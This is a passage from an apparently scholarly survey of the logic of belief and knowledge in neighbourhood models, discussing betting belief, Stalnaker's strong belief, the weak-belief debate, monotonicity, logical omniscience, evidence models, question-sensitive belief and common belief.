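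Van Eijck and Li (2017) say that (c) expresses "that what is believed is also known". Taken literally, this is Bφ → Kφ, which would rule out the bold beliefs that their argument starts from. Perhaps they mean that each believed set lies inside the known set [w]. That describes (c) correctly, but it doesn't mean that the agent knows what she believes.

The principle that agents believe what they know, Kφ → Bφ, comes from condition (n), which puts [w] on the list. The 2016 paper also contains a proof from axioms, which uses (n) and monotonicity, the latter in the form of the axiom K(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). The symbol ⊤ stands for an arbitrary logical truth.

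1. If φ is true, then so is ⊤ → φ. This is a matter of logic, so the agent knows it, and by the closure of knowledge Kφ → K(⊤ → φ).
2. By monotonicity, K(⊤ → φ) → (B⊤ → Bφ).
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give Kφ → (B⊤ → Bφ).
4. By (n), B⊤. Therefore Kφ → Bφ.

The proof does not use (c). It needs monotonicity only because the axioms give no other way to derive one belief from another. It would be enough to assume the weaker principle that an agent who knows that two sentences are equivalent believes both or neither, since anyone who knows φ knows that φ is equivalent to ⊤. In the models, the rule for belief sentences already guarantees this weaker principle, so (n) suffices there.

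Van Eijck and Li derive (n) from their other conditions rather than assuming it, and strong commitment alone is enough. Under strong commitment, an agent who does not believe the complement of X believes every proposition strictly weaker than X. Let X be ∅, whose complement is [w]. If she did not believe [w], she would believe every non-empty subset of her cell, including [w] itself. So she believes [w].

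### The perfect believer

Knowledge in these models obeys S5, which includes negative introspection, so an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. This has a strange consequence once the model includes belief. Suppose the agent does not know φ.

1. By negative introspection, K¬Kφ.
2. She believes what she knows, so B¬Kφ.
3. By determinacy, she does not also believe the opposite, so ¬BKφ.

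The contrapositive is BKφ → Kφ, so if she believes that she knows something, she does know it. The last step could also use no-inconsistency instead of determinacy. If Kφ is false throughout her cell, the set of worlds in the cell where Kφ is true is ∅, which is not on her list.

Suppose a spectator misreads a number on a saddlecloth and is sure that she saw horse 1 win, when horse 2 won. She believes that she knows that horse 1 won. S5 rules this case out. Since horse 1 did not win, she does not know that it did. In S5 she must then know that she does not know this, so she cannot believe that she does.

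Logicians call this the perfect believer problem, or Voorbraak's paradox. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, object that we meet people every day who believe they know things they do not know. They suggest that epistemology began with this experience, and point to Plato's dialogues. They also report that "essentially all philosophers" reject negative introspection. The same problem arises outside neighbourhood semantics, in the relational models that Bjorndahl and Sink describe, where knowledge also obeys S5 and the agent knows what she does and does not believe.

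How damaging it is depends on what K represents. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (Bjorndahl and Özgün, 2017) distinguishes evidence that an agent already has from evidence that she could find. If K is based on the evidence she already has, she knows whatever that evidence entails. Someone who measures her height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, knows that she is less than 6 feet tall. A card player who holds three aces knows that her opponent does not hold two.

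The perfect believer is easier to understand if K means "my evidence in hand entails that". The spectator's glimpse of the number did not entail that horse 1 won, so when she believed that she knew it, she was mistaken about what her evidence entailed. Bjorndahl and Özgün assume that agents do not make this kind of mistake. This is still an idealisation, but a more modest one than assuming that nobody ever wrongly thinks she knows something in the everyday sense.

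Negative introspection also affects how an agent regards her own bold beliefs:

(Bφ ∧ ¬Kφ) → B(φ ∧ ¬Kφ)

If she does not know φ, she knows that she does not. She combines her beliefs with what she knows, so if she believes φ without knowing it, she believes "φ, but I do not know that φ". In the three-horse race, she believes that horse 1 will lose and that she does not know it will, which sounds right for someone placing a bet.

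By contrast, no agent in these models believes a sentence of the similar form "φ, but I do not believe that φ". Such sentences are called Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore, who noticed how absurd they are to assert. If an agent believes φ, she does so at every world in her cell, so the Moore sentence is false throughout the cell and its overlap is ∅. If she does not believe φ, the Moore sentence has the same overlap as φ, and that overlap is not on her list.

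### Stalnaker's strong belief

Robert Stalnaker proposed a logic for a much more confident kind of belief. He understands belief as subjective certainty, a state that the agent cannot distinguish from knowledge. Someone who believes φ in this sense also believes that she knows φ:

Bφ → BKφ

Adding Stalnaker's principle to an epistemic neighbourhood model would make belief and knowledge coincide. If the agent believes φ, then by the principle she believes that she knows φ, and by the perfect believer result she does know it. Conversely, she believes whatever she knows. If the principle holds for every proposition, the only neighbourhood left on her list is [w].

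Stalnaker avoids the collapse by rejecting negative introspection for knowledge. He keeps truth, closure and positive introspection, the last only "provisionally". He also assumes that belief is consistent, that agents believe what they know, and that they know what they do and do not believe. From these assumptions he derives a definition of belief in terms of knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

In Stalnaker's logic, an agent believes φ exactly when, for all she knows, she knows φ. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives the proof.

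- Suppose Bφ. By the strong belief principle, BKφ. Belief is consistent, so ¬B¬Kφ. She believes whatever she knows, so she does not know ¬Kφ either, which gives ¬K¬Kφ.
- Suppose ¬Bφ. She knows what she does not believe, so K¬Bφ. If she knew φ she would believe it, and she knows this too, so K¬Kφ. Turned round, this means that if ¬K¬Kφ, then Bφ.

A model with two worlds shows how Stalnaker's logic allows for the mistaken spectator. At w₁ horse 1 has won, and she considers only w₁ possible because her view of the race rules out every alternative. At w₂ horse 2 has won, and she considers both w₁ and w₂ possible. At w₂ she does not know that horse 1 won, because it did not. But she does not know that she doesn't know it, because she considers w₁ possible and at w₁ she does know it. So at w₂ she falsely believes both that horse 1 won and that she knows it.

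The drawback is that the relation between worlds is no longer symmetric. She considers w₁ possible at w₂, but not w₂ at w₁. The worlds no longer divide into cells, so condition (c) cannot be stated in its usual form. Belief in the example is still bolder than knowledge, since the strongest proposition she knows at w₂ is {w₁, w₂} and the strongest she believes there is {w₁}.

Strong belief also differs from betting belief in obeying KD45, so it is closed under conjunction. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* examines how much of this still holds if knowledge is not positively introspective either. If one keeps Stalnaker's other axioms, the logic of belief remains exactly KD45. If one instead defines Bφ as ¬K¬Kφ and adds only the axiom ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ to truth and closure for knowledge, belief is no longer closed under conjunction.

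In the paper's counterexample, the agent at w₁ considers w₂ and w₃ possible. At w₂ she knows p, but q is false, and at w₃ she knows q, but p is false. She therefore believes p and believes q, but she does not believe p ∧ q, because she doesn't know both at any world she considers possible. For beliefs that are not about other beliefs, the resulting logic is that of neighbourhood lists that satisfy monotonicity, contain W, and have no two disjoint members. Given monotonicity, the last requirement is equivalent to determinacy. One can therefore arrive at these conditions, which do not include closure under conjunction, without starting from probability.

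Bjorndahl and Özgün keep Stalnaker's insight in a different way. They retain S5 for knowledge based on evidence in hand, and argue that his principle, Bφ → BKφ, is implausible for such knowledge. An agent can be certain of φ without being certain that her present evidence guarantees it, "lest we lose the distinction between belief and knowledge". They replace the principle with Bφ → B□φ, where □φ means that there is evidence for φ that would let her know it. The spectator is certain that horse 1 won, so she expects that the photo finish would prove it. She can be wrong about that without being wrong about what she has already seen. Two further principles make belief definable from knowledge and knowability. Roughly, she believes φ when it is true in "most" of the possibilities she has not ruled out, with "most" defined topologically.

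*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* agrees with Wolfgang Lenzen that there are many concepts of belief, each with its own logic. This seems a sensible way to understand the difference between van Eijck's and Stalnaker's accounts. Someone who bets on a horse and someone who is certain she saw it win are in different mental states, but we call both states belief.

### Bold content and weak evidence

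A bold belief is strong in content, but the attitude of believing it may be weak, in that it may require little evidence. A stronger proposition is never more probable than a weaker one that it entails, so an agent who wants to form bolder beliefs on the same evidence must accept a lower standard for belief.

Threshold belief makes the trade-off exact. If an agent with threshold t believes X, the worlds in her cell that X excludes have a total probability below 1 − t. Consider a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets and one winner. If the agent knows only this, a single belief can exclude the following numbers of tickets:

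| Standard | Smallest set of tickets she can believe contains the winner | Most tickets one belief can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 91 | 9 |
| Threshold 0.5 (betting belief) | 51 | 49 |

The conditions on neighbourhoods do not require an agent to have good evidence. Van Eijck and Li describe Alice, who has bought one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 and believes, "somewhat irrationally", that it will win. Her belief excludes 9,999 of the 10,000 worlds in her cell. Her list contains every proposition that is true if her ticket wins, and it satisfies monotonicity, no-inconsistency and determinacy. To treat it as a list of betting beliefs, we would have to suppose she gives her ticket a probability above ½.

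### Is everyday belief weak?

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that belief in ordinary life requires relatively little confidence. On their view, one only has to think something likely to believe it, but one needs something closer to complete confidence to be entitled to assert it. They therefore reject "entitlement equality", the thesis that asserting a proposition and believing it require the same evidence.

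Their case rests largely on how English speakers use "believe" and "think". Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, reviews the main evidence:

- One can say that Mary believes it's raining but is not sure that it is, without making her sound irrational.
- "Mary does not believe it will rain" normally means that she believes it will not rain. Linguists call this neg-raising. It is typical of weak verbs. "John does not want to exercise" means that he wants not to, but "John does not need to exercise" does not mean that he needs not to. "Mary is not sure it will rain" behaves like "need".
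- At the start of the season, a football fan who is asked which team she believes will win the league may name the likeliest one, even if she thinks it will probably not win.
- It sounds contradictory to say that someone thinks Spurs will win but does not believe they will. If "believe" had a separate strong sense, there should be a way to hear this as true.

Hawthorne and colleagues tentatively suggest that to believe something, one must consider it significantly more likely than the salient alternatives and give it a probability above some minimum that varies with context. Betting belief is similar but a little stronger. Banker i, who thinks firm a has a chance of exactly ½ of winning the takeover, might well answer "firm a" when asked who will win, but does not believe this in the betting sense.

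The weak view also makes better sense of agents who believe "φ, but I do not know that φ". It would be odd for Mary to assert "It's raining, but I do not know that it is". If belief required as much confidence as assertion, it would presumably be odd for her to believe it too. On the weak view, belief requires less confidence, so she may reasonably believe it even though she should not assert it.

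Williamson defends a stronger notion, outright belief. To believe p outright is to be disposed to rely on p as a premise when deciding what to do, roughly as one relies on what one knows. Williamson argues that no degree of confidence amounts to this, and gives the example of Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She gives her ticket a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. According to Williamson, Lottie was not mistaken about anything, since the chance really was 0.9999. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that her ticket would lose, so her high confidence was not a belief.

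The argument depends on whether Lottie is described correctly. A defender of weak belief can reply that anyone so confident that her ticket will lose does believe it, and that Lottie was wrong, though not unreasonable. In van Eijck and Renne's models, she does have this belief for any threshold below 0.9999.

Williamson also describes Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tail is 1, but she does not rule out that every toss lands heads. If she ruled out that sequence because its probability is zero, she would have to rule out every other sequence for the same reason, although she knows that one of them will occur. This is a problem for equating knowledge with probability 1 as well as for weak belief. Van Eijck and Renne avoid this problem by requiring that every world has positive probability, but no probability measure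 can give positive probability to every infinite sequence of tosses.

Williamson replies that neg-raising cannot mean that not believing p is the same as believing its negation, because people are often undecided. For example, an agent with betting beliefs who is about to toss a fair coin believes neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails. Hawthorne and colleagues accept this point, and Williamson concludes that neg-raising is only circumstantial evidence that belief is weak. He also offers examples in which "believe" seems strong. A preacher who tells a congregation that they must believe Jesus can save them does not mean that they must think it likely. Epistemologists also debated for decades whether knowledge is justified true belief plus something else, without complaining that belief was too weak a condition. Williamson concludes that the strength of "believe" varies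 with context, and that it expresses outright belief in some contexts, perhaps many.

Other critics explain the same usage differently. Sarah Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, argues that strictly speaking we believe only what we are certain of, and that we often attribute belief loosely, much as we say that someone arrived at three when she arrived at two minutes past. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, points out that English has everyday ways to attribute belief besides "believe" and "think". Several of them show no neg-raising and also fail the other test of weakness that Clarke finds in Hawthorne and colleagues' paper. So even if "believe" and "think" are weak, the ordinary concept of belief may not be. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* calls the weak view "currently popular" but argues that its defenders have trouble applying their usual methods to beliefs in conditionals,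 such as the belief that if it rains the race will be slow.

The linguistic evidence seems to favour Williamson's middle position, since neither the uncertain Mary nor the preacher sounds wrong in using the word. Van Eijck and Li can accept that position. If all belief required certainty, their first premise would be false, and since they equate certainty with knowledge, an agent would believe only what she knew. But they need only one ordinary attitude that falls short of certainty, and thinking something likely is one, whether or not "belief" is the best name for it.

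## Monotonicity: believing what your beliefs are known to entail

An agent with monotonic beliefs believes whatever she knows to follow from something she believes. As a condition on her list, monotonicity is:

(m) If X ∈ N(w) and X ⊆ Y ⊆ [w], then Y ∈ N(w).

Suppose she cannot rule out a win by any of the three horses, and believes that horse 1 will win. Then {w₁} is on her list and, by (m), so are {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃} and W. So she also believes that horse 3 will lose and that horse 2 will lose. Of the 128 possible lists that contain W, only 19 satisfy (m).

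The corresponding axiom, which van Eijck and Renne label (KBM), is

K(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

Here φ → ψ is false only at worlds where φ is true and ψ is false. The axiom holds in every model that satisfies (m). Suppose that K(φ → ψ) and Bφ are true at w.

1. No world in the cell makes φ true and ψ false, so [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ [w] ∩ ⟦ψ⟧.
2. By the rule for belief sentences, [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is a neighbourhood.
3. By (m), [w] ∩ ⟦ψ⟧ is a neighbourhood too, so Bψ is true at w.

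Conversely, the axiom can fail if a list breaks (m), because the list then contains some X but omits some weaker Y within the cell. Let p be true exactly at the worlds in X and q exactly at those in Y. Then the agent knows p → q and believes p but does not believe q.

Logics without a knowledge operator usually have, in place of the axiom, the rule that if φ → ψ is provable, so is Bφ → Bψ. The rule covers only logical consequences, whereas the axiom also covers consequences that depend on what the agent knows. For example, an agent who has ruled out a win by horse 3 knows that if horse 1 loses, horse 2 wins, although this is not a truth of logic. In epistemic neighbourhood models the axiom follows from the rule, because an agent combines her beliefs with what she knows. If she believes φ and knows φ → ψ, she believes φ ∧ (φ → ψ), which logically entails ψ.

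### Known and believed implications

Closure under believed implication looks almost the same:

B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

The only difference is that the agent believes the implication instead of knowing it. Betting belief is monotonic but does not have this property. Van Eijck shows this with a model of three equally probable worlds that the agent cannot tell apart:

| World | Probability | p | q | p → q |
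|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | ⅓ | true | false | false |
| v | ⅓ | false | false | true |
| u | ⅓ | true | true | true |

The propositions p and p → q each have probability ⅔, but q has probability ⅓. The agent therefore believes p and believes p → q, but does not believe q. The horse race has the same structure, with "horse 1 loses" as p and "horse 2 wins" as q.

She believes p, which is false at v, and p → q, which is false at w. Both are true only at u, which is too improbable to support a belief. If she knew p → q, it would be true throughout her cell, so q would be true wherever p is and at least as probable as p. In the example, w would drop out of the cell, leaving u and v with probability ½ each. The probability of q would rise to ½ and that of p would fall to ½, so she would believe neither.

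In epistemic neighbourhood models, closure under believed implication is stronger than monotonicity. An agent who knows φ → ψ also believes it, so if she believes φ, closure under believed implication requires her to believe ψ. This closure condition is equivalent to monotonicity together with closure under conjunction.

- Suppose belief is monotonic and closed under believed implication, and the agent believes φ and believes ψ. She knows the logical truth ψ → (φ → (φ ∧ ψ)), so by monotonicity she believes φ → (φ ∧ ψ). Since she believes φ, closure under believed implication gives her φ ∧ ψ.
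- Suppose belief is monotonic and closed under conjunction, and the agent believes φ and believes φ → ψ. She believes their conjunction, φ ∧ (φ → ψ). This entails ψ, so by monotonicity she believes ψ.

The equivalence fails without monotonicity. The list {{w₁}, W} is closed under conjunction, since the intersection of its two members is {w₁}. An agent with this list believes that horse 1 wins. The agent also believes that if horse 1 wins then horse 3 loses, since this proposition is true at every world and is therefore W. But the agent does not believe that horse 3 loses, because that proposition is not on the list.

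So anyone who keeps monotonicity and rejects closure under conjunction must also reject closure under believed implication. Inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ is a basic step in reasoning, and it is still valid, since ψ is true whenever both premises are. But two premises that are each probably true may not be probably true together.

### Safe bets and commitments

The betting interpretation gives an argument for monotonicity. If X entails Y within the cell, a bet on Y pays at every world where a bet on X pays, and perhaps at others. An agent who accepts a bet on X therefore has no reason to refuse a bet on Y with the same stake and prize. In terms of probability, P_w(Y) is at least P_w(X), so if P_w(X) is above the threshold, P_w(Y) is too. Van Eijck mentions a special case, that an agent with a betting belief in p ∧ q has betting beliefs in p and in q.

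This argument works for any threshold, including those below ½, where determinacy fails. It also works without exact probabilities, because any measure of confidence gives a monotonic list if it never ranks a proposition below one that entails it. The lower bounds that Guallart uses for people without definite probabilities have this property.

Another argument is that believing something commits a person to its consequences. Someone who believes that horse 1 will win, and knows that only one horse can win, cannot reasonably remain undecided about whether horse 2 will lose. If she has doubts about horse 2 losing, she should also doubt that horse 1 will win.

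The commitment argument does not depend on probability, but it may justify more than monotonicity. If believing φ and believing ψ are both commitments, the person seems equally committed to what φ and ψ entail together, which leads to closure under conjunction. The betting argument does not imply this, since a bet on φ ∧ ψ can lose when a bet on φ wins. It therefore seems to better support a logic that includes monotonicity but not closure under conjunction.

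### Logical omniscience

The main objection to monotonicity is that real people do not see everything that follows from their beliefs. Lismont and Mongin report "general agreement" that monotonicity is at the core of the problem of logical omniscience. They list four reasons that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern give for thinking that people fall short:

- They may be unaware of some of the matters involved.
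- They may lack the computational resources to work out the consequences.
- They may not know the relevant mathematical rules.
- They may have inconsistent "frames of mind", and so hold beliefs that they never bring together.

Dropping monotonicity only partly helps with the first three reasons. Consider a spectator who believes that horse 1 will win and has never heard of showjumping. If her beliefs are monotonic, she also believes that horse 1 will win or the showjumping is off. Without monotonicity, she need not believe this, but she still believes that horse 1 will win and the showjumping is either on or off, because this sentence is true at exactly the same worlds as "horse 1 will win".

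Limited resources and ignorance of rules raise the same difficulty. Someone who believes that a stand has 17 × 43 seats may not have worked out that it has 731, but the two descriptions express the same proposition, so in this semantics she believes both or neither. The same holds for someone who has never learned to reverse a conditional, who may believe "if it rains, the race is off" without having considered the equivalent "if the race is on, it is not raining". Without monotonicity, an agent need not believe the weaker consequences of what she believes, but she must still believe everything equivalent to it, however hard the equivalence is to see.

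Separate frames of mind are mostly a problem for closure under conjunction, as Lismont and Mongin suggest. A person who believes φ in one frame of mind and φ → ψ in another may never put the two together. Epistemic neighbourhood models already allow for this, since they omit closure under conjunction. In these models she still combines each belief with what she knows, but this follows from the rule for belief sentences, so dropping monotonicity would not change it.

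Dropping monotonicity alone also allows odd agents, whose missing beliefs do not look like failures to work something out. If φ entails ψ, then φ and φ ∧ ψ are true at the same worlds, so an agent who believes φ but not ψ also believes φ ∧ ψ. For example, the agent with the list {{w₁}, W} believes that horse 1 will win and horse 2 will lose, but does not believe that horse 2 will lose.

Still, dropping monotonicity would make some difference in models without condition (n), which by itself makes an agent believe every theorem. In *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge* (1994), Lismont and Mongin point out that under monotonicity, an agent who believes anything believes every theorem. If her beliefs are closed only under equivalence, she believes every theorem if she believes one of them, a consequence they call "still unpleasant" but weaker.

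Defenders of monotonicity can reply that B describes what a person's beliefs commit her to, or what an ideal reasoner in her position would believe, rather than what she has consciously concluded. A similar idea is common in computer science, where a process in a network counts as "knowing" whatever is true in every network state compatible with its own local state. The process does not have to infer anything. Lismont and Mongin describe this as an "external" view of knowledge, on which the scientist ascribes knowledge that the agent has not computed. They leave open whether such a concept applies to players who reason about a game.

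The reply is reasonable, but it limits what the models can be used for. A spectator may turn down a bet on a consequence of her beliefs because she has not noticed that it follows from them, and a model of her commitments will then predict her behaviour wrongly. However, probability theory involves the same idealisation, since it never assigns a proposition a lower probability than something that entails it. Anyone who represents a person's confidence by a probability measure has already accepted monotonicity for threshold belief.

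### Evidence that is not closed under entailment

In evidence models, a neighbourhood is a piece of evidence rather than a believed proposition. In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013) let E(w) be the set of propositions that an agent's sources support at w. A piece of evidence can be false, and two pieces can contradict each other. The only requirements are that E(w) contains W and does not contain ∅.

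They do not require the agent's set of evidence, E(w), to be monotonic, because they regard monotonicity as a property of the propositions that evidence supports, not of the evidence itself. An agent has evidence for φ when some piece of evidence entails φ. This is the loose rule for reading a list, and under it an agent with evidence for φ also has evidence for everything φ entails.

The distinction matters because the agent forms her beliefs by combining pieces of evidence. She combines as many as she can without inconsistency, and van Benthem and colleagues call each such maximal collection a scenario. (In infinite models, a collection is consistent if any finite number of its pieces have a world in common.) She believes whatever is true at every world that is compatible with all the evidence in at least one scenario.

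Suppose one witness reports that horse 1 won and another that horse 2 won. The agent's evidence is

E(w) = {{w₁}, {w₂}, W}

There are two scenarios, {{w₁}, W} and {{w₂}, W}. The first leaves only w₁ possible, and the second leaves only w₂. She therefore believes that horse 1 or horse 2 won, so she also believes that horse 3 lost.

Now suppose we add everything that the two reports entail, so that the list also contains {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃} and {w₂, w₃}. This creates a third scenario, {{w₁, w₃}, {w₂, w₃}, W}, whose members have only w₃ in common. It is maximal, because adding {w₁}, {w₂} or {w₁, w₂} would leave no world common to all its members. The agent no longer believes that horse 3 lost, although neither witness suggested that it had won. This happens because the consequences of each report now count as separate evidence, so they can be combined without the report itself.

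*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes 2025) uses a more recent version of these models, which gives the same result in this example. Agents can combine evidence by disjunction, and by conjunction when the result is consistent. An agent believes P when she has a piece of evidence that entails P and is consistent with all her other evidence. The two witnesses contradict each other, but "horse 1 or horse 2 won" is consistent with both reports, so the agent can base a belief on it. No combination of the reports yields "horse 1 or horse 3 won", so her evidence does not include it.

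In both versions of evidence models, an agent who believes P believes everything that P entails, so these models are not a case against monotonic belief. Monotonicity fails only for the evidence from which she forms her beliefs. In van Benthem and colleagues' version, her beliefs are also closed under conjunction, because she believes exactly what is true at every world in a fixed set.

### Belief as an answer to a question

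A more direct challenge comes from philosophers who think that a belief can be one's best guess at the answer to a question. In *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief* (2024), Jovićević gives the example of a marble drawn at random from an urn containing 40 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 15 yellow marbles. If the question is what colour the marble is, it seems fine to say "I think it's blue" and odd to say "I think it's not blue". If the question is whether the marble is blue, it is the other way round.

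Jovićević represents a question as a partition, which divides the worlds into groups that do not overlap, one for each complete answer. An agent believes φ relative to a question when two conditions hold:

1. φ is one of the complete answers.
2. φ is more probable than each of the other complete answers.

Relative to the question about colour, the agent believes that the marble is blue, which has probability 0.4. By the definition, she does not believe that it is blue or green, because that proposition is not a complete answer, even though it has probability 0.7. So monotonicity fails, and the agent lacks a belief that is weaker and much more probable than one she has.

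Her list contains only "blue". She does not even believe everything she knows, because "the marble is blue, green, red or yellow" is not a complete answer either. Her beliefs are still closed under conjunction, because she has only one. This is the reverse of betting belief in the horse race, which is monotonic but not closed under conjunction.

Jovićević discusses the failure of other rules of inference. In an example from *A Puzzle About Weak Belief*, Alice and Bob roll a fair die. Alice wins if it lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob wins otherwise. Relative to the question of who will win, one may believe that Alice will win, and also that if the die lands above 3, Bob will win. The second belief is reasonable because Bob wins on two of the three numbers above 3. By modus tollens (from "if φ then ψ" and "not ψ", infer "not φ"), the die will not land above 3. But the chance of that is only ½,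 and one should not believe it.

In Jovićević's semantics, to believe a conditional is to believe its consequent on the supposition of its antecedent, so "if" does not mean the same as the arrow in (KBM). But the result for betting belief is the same with the arrow. "The die does not land above 3 or Bob wins" has probability 5/6, "Alice wins" has 2/3, and the conclusion has exactly 1/2. Jovićević also expects other rules to fail, such as the inference from "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q" to Q. Jovićević argues that we should reject a closure rule when it excludes beliefs that seem reasonable.

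The case against modus tollens is more convincing than the case against monotonicity. In the die example, modus tollens would require the agent to believe something no more likely than a fair coin landing heads. In the urn example, monotonicity requires her only to believe something more probable than what she already believes. It would sound odd for someone who thinks the marble is blue to say "I think it's blue or green", but perhaps only because she could have given a more informative answer. The 2024 examples also assume a context in which only complete answers are acceptable.

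Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, drops that assumption and restores monotonicity for any fixed question. The new model compares each answer with rivals that are equally informative, meaning they contain the same number of complete answers. An answer wins if it is more than t times as probable as each rival. The most informative winner is the agent's strongest belief, and she believes everything it entails.

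The urn now holds 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. With t = 1, the agent believes that the marble is blue, because 0.45 is greater than 0.3, and so she also believes that it is blue or green. A more cautious agent, with t = 1.5, believes only that it is blue or green. She does not believe that it is blue, because 0.45 is not greater than 1.5 × 0.3. She believes that it is blue or green because the probability of this, 0.75, is greater than 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, where 0.45 is the probability of its strongest admissible rival, "green or red". ("Blue or red" is not a rival, because it includes red but omits green, which is more probable.)

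An agent can still stop believing a consequence when the question changes. With t = 1, she believes, relative to the question about colour, that the marble is blue, and therefore that it is blue or green. Relative to the question whether it is blue, her strongest belief is that it is not, which does not entail that it is blue or green. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) also combines sensitivity to questions with closure under entailment. On this view, it can be rational to think something that one considers very improbable, but one then also thinks whatever it entails. An account can therefore treat belief as guessing without giving up monotonicity.

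Questions may also help separate equivalent beliefs, which a list of propositions cannot do. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe a common approach that represents a belief as a pair of a question and an answer to it. "Horse 1 loses" could then be an answer to "Does horse 1 win?", and "horse 2 or horse 3 wins" an answer to "Which horse wins?". Both answers are the set {w₂, w₃}, but the questions differ, so an agent could have one belief without the other. Teague, in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, objects that this is not enough, because a version of the closure problem recurs for attitudes such as wondering.

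### Common belief

Monotonicity also has a role in the logic of common belief. A proposition φ is common belief in a group (Cφ) when everyone believes it (Eφ), everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Earlier logics of common belief used relational models and so took on all their assumptions about individual believers. Lismont and Mongin conclude in their survey that, of the conditions on individual belief, "only monotonicity has thusfar proved indispensable".

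A formula cannot be infinitely long, so their logic describes C by its relation to E. The central principle is the fixed-point axiom:

Cφ → E(Cφ ∧ φ)

If φ is common belief (Cφ), everyone believes both φ and that φ is common belief. A second principle, the rule of induction, lets one infer Eφ → Cφ from a proof of φ → Eφ, where Eφ means that everyone believes φ. The rule covers public events, such as Lismont and Mongin's example of an ambulance roaring in the street, which perhaps cannot happen without everyone there believing that it is happening.

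Lismont and Mongin (1995), in *Belief closure*, give a matching definition for neighbourhood models. A proposition P is belief-closed if everyone believes P at every world where P is true. Cφ is true at w when there is a belief-closed proposition P that entails φ and that everyone believes at w. The fixed-point axiom follows from this definition together with monotonicity:

1. Suppose Cφ is true at w, and let P be a proposition that meets the definition.
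2. At every world in P, everyone believes P, because P is belief-closed. So P meets the definition at those worlds too, and Cφ is true throughout P.
3. P also entails φ, so it entails Cφ ∧ φ.
4. Everyone believes P at w, so by monotonicity everyone believes Cφ ∧ φ at w.

The axiom attributes belief in a conjunction to everyone, but the proof does not need closure under conjunction. Nobody has to combine a belief in φ with a belief in Cφ, because both follow from the single belief P. The same reasoning gives the familiar levels of common belief. Everyone believes φ because P entails φ. This holds at every world in P, so P also entails Eφ. By monotonicity, everyone then believes Eφ, and so on.

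A simpler definition of common belief, as the truth of Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on for every finite number of steps, is too weak in monotonic neighbourhood models, although the two definitions are equivalent in relational models. A small version of a construction in *Belief closure* shows why. Let the worlds be 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by one last world, ω. At each world, everyone believes exactly the propositions true at some earlier world. These lists are monotonic, since a weaker proposition is true at all the same earlier worlds.

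Let p be true everywhere. Then Ep is true at every world except 0, which has no earlier world. EEp is true from world 2 onwards, EEEp from world 3, and so on. All these sentences are true at ω, but p is not common belief there. Any non-empty belief-closed proposition would have a first world, where everyone would have to believe it. They don't, because it is not true at any earlier world. The empty proposition does not make p common belief either, since nobody ever believes it.

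At ω, the believers in this example believe many propositions together with their complements, so they violate determinacy. But the example satisfies monotonicity, which is all that the logic assumes about individuals. Common belief is still positively introspective, meaning that if φ is common belief, it is common belief that φ is common belief. This holds even if individuals sometimes believe something without believing that they believe it.

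Some critics argue that common belief is impossible because nobody can carry out infinitely many steps of reasoning. Lismont and Mongin reply that people with a common belief may derive "everyone believes that everyone believes ..." to a depth of a thousand, but need not have done so.

Common belief does not even require full monotonicity. In *A non-minimal but very weak axiomatization of common belief*, Lismont and Mongin replace it with closure under logical equivalence and a restricted rule that if φ → ψ is provable, then so is Cφ → Bψ for each individual. People must then believe the consequences of what is common belief, but they need not believe all the consequences of their private beliefs.

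A model with two worlds, w₁ and w₂, and two agents shows that the restricted rule is weaker than monotonicity. At both worlds, one agent's list is {∅, W} and the other's is {W}. The first list is not monotonic, because it contains ∅ but neither {w₁} nor {w₂}. The restricted rule still holds, because W is the only proposition that both agents believe, and no other proposition is weaker than W. Lismont and Mongin would have preferred to assume only closure under equivalence, but found technical and conceptual difficulties. If common belief is monotonic, their restricted rule is equivalent to Cφ → Eφ, the requirement that everyone believes whatever is common belief.

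## No-inconsistency: never believing the impossible

An agent who believes every proposition has monotonic beliefs, since nothing that follows from her beliefs is missing from her list. No-inconsistency rules her out:

(ni) ∅ is not a member of N(w).

The corresponding axiom is ¬B⊥, where ⊥ stands for any contradiction. A contradiction is true at no world, so its overlap with the agent's knowledge cell is ∅. By the rule for belief sentences, she believes it exactly when ∅ is on her list.

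Among agents with monotonic beliefs, (ni) excludes only the one who believes everything. The empty set entails every proposition, so a monotonic list that contains ∅ also contains every other subset of the cell. With three worlds in a cell, 18 of the 19 monotonic lists that contain W satisfy (ni). Without monotonicity, (ni) excludes half of the 128 lists that contain W.

### Contradictions and known falsehoods

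Van Eijck explains the condition as ensuring "that no logical falsehood is believed". In epistemic neighbourhood models, it also prevents an agent from believing anything that she knows to be false:

K¬φ → ¬Bφ

If K¬φ is true at w, then φ is false throughout [w], so [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ = ∅. By (ni), the empty set is not on the list, so Bφ is false at w.

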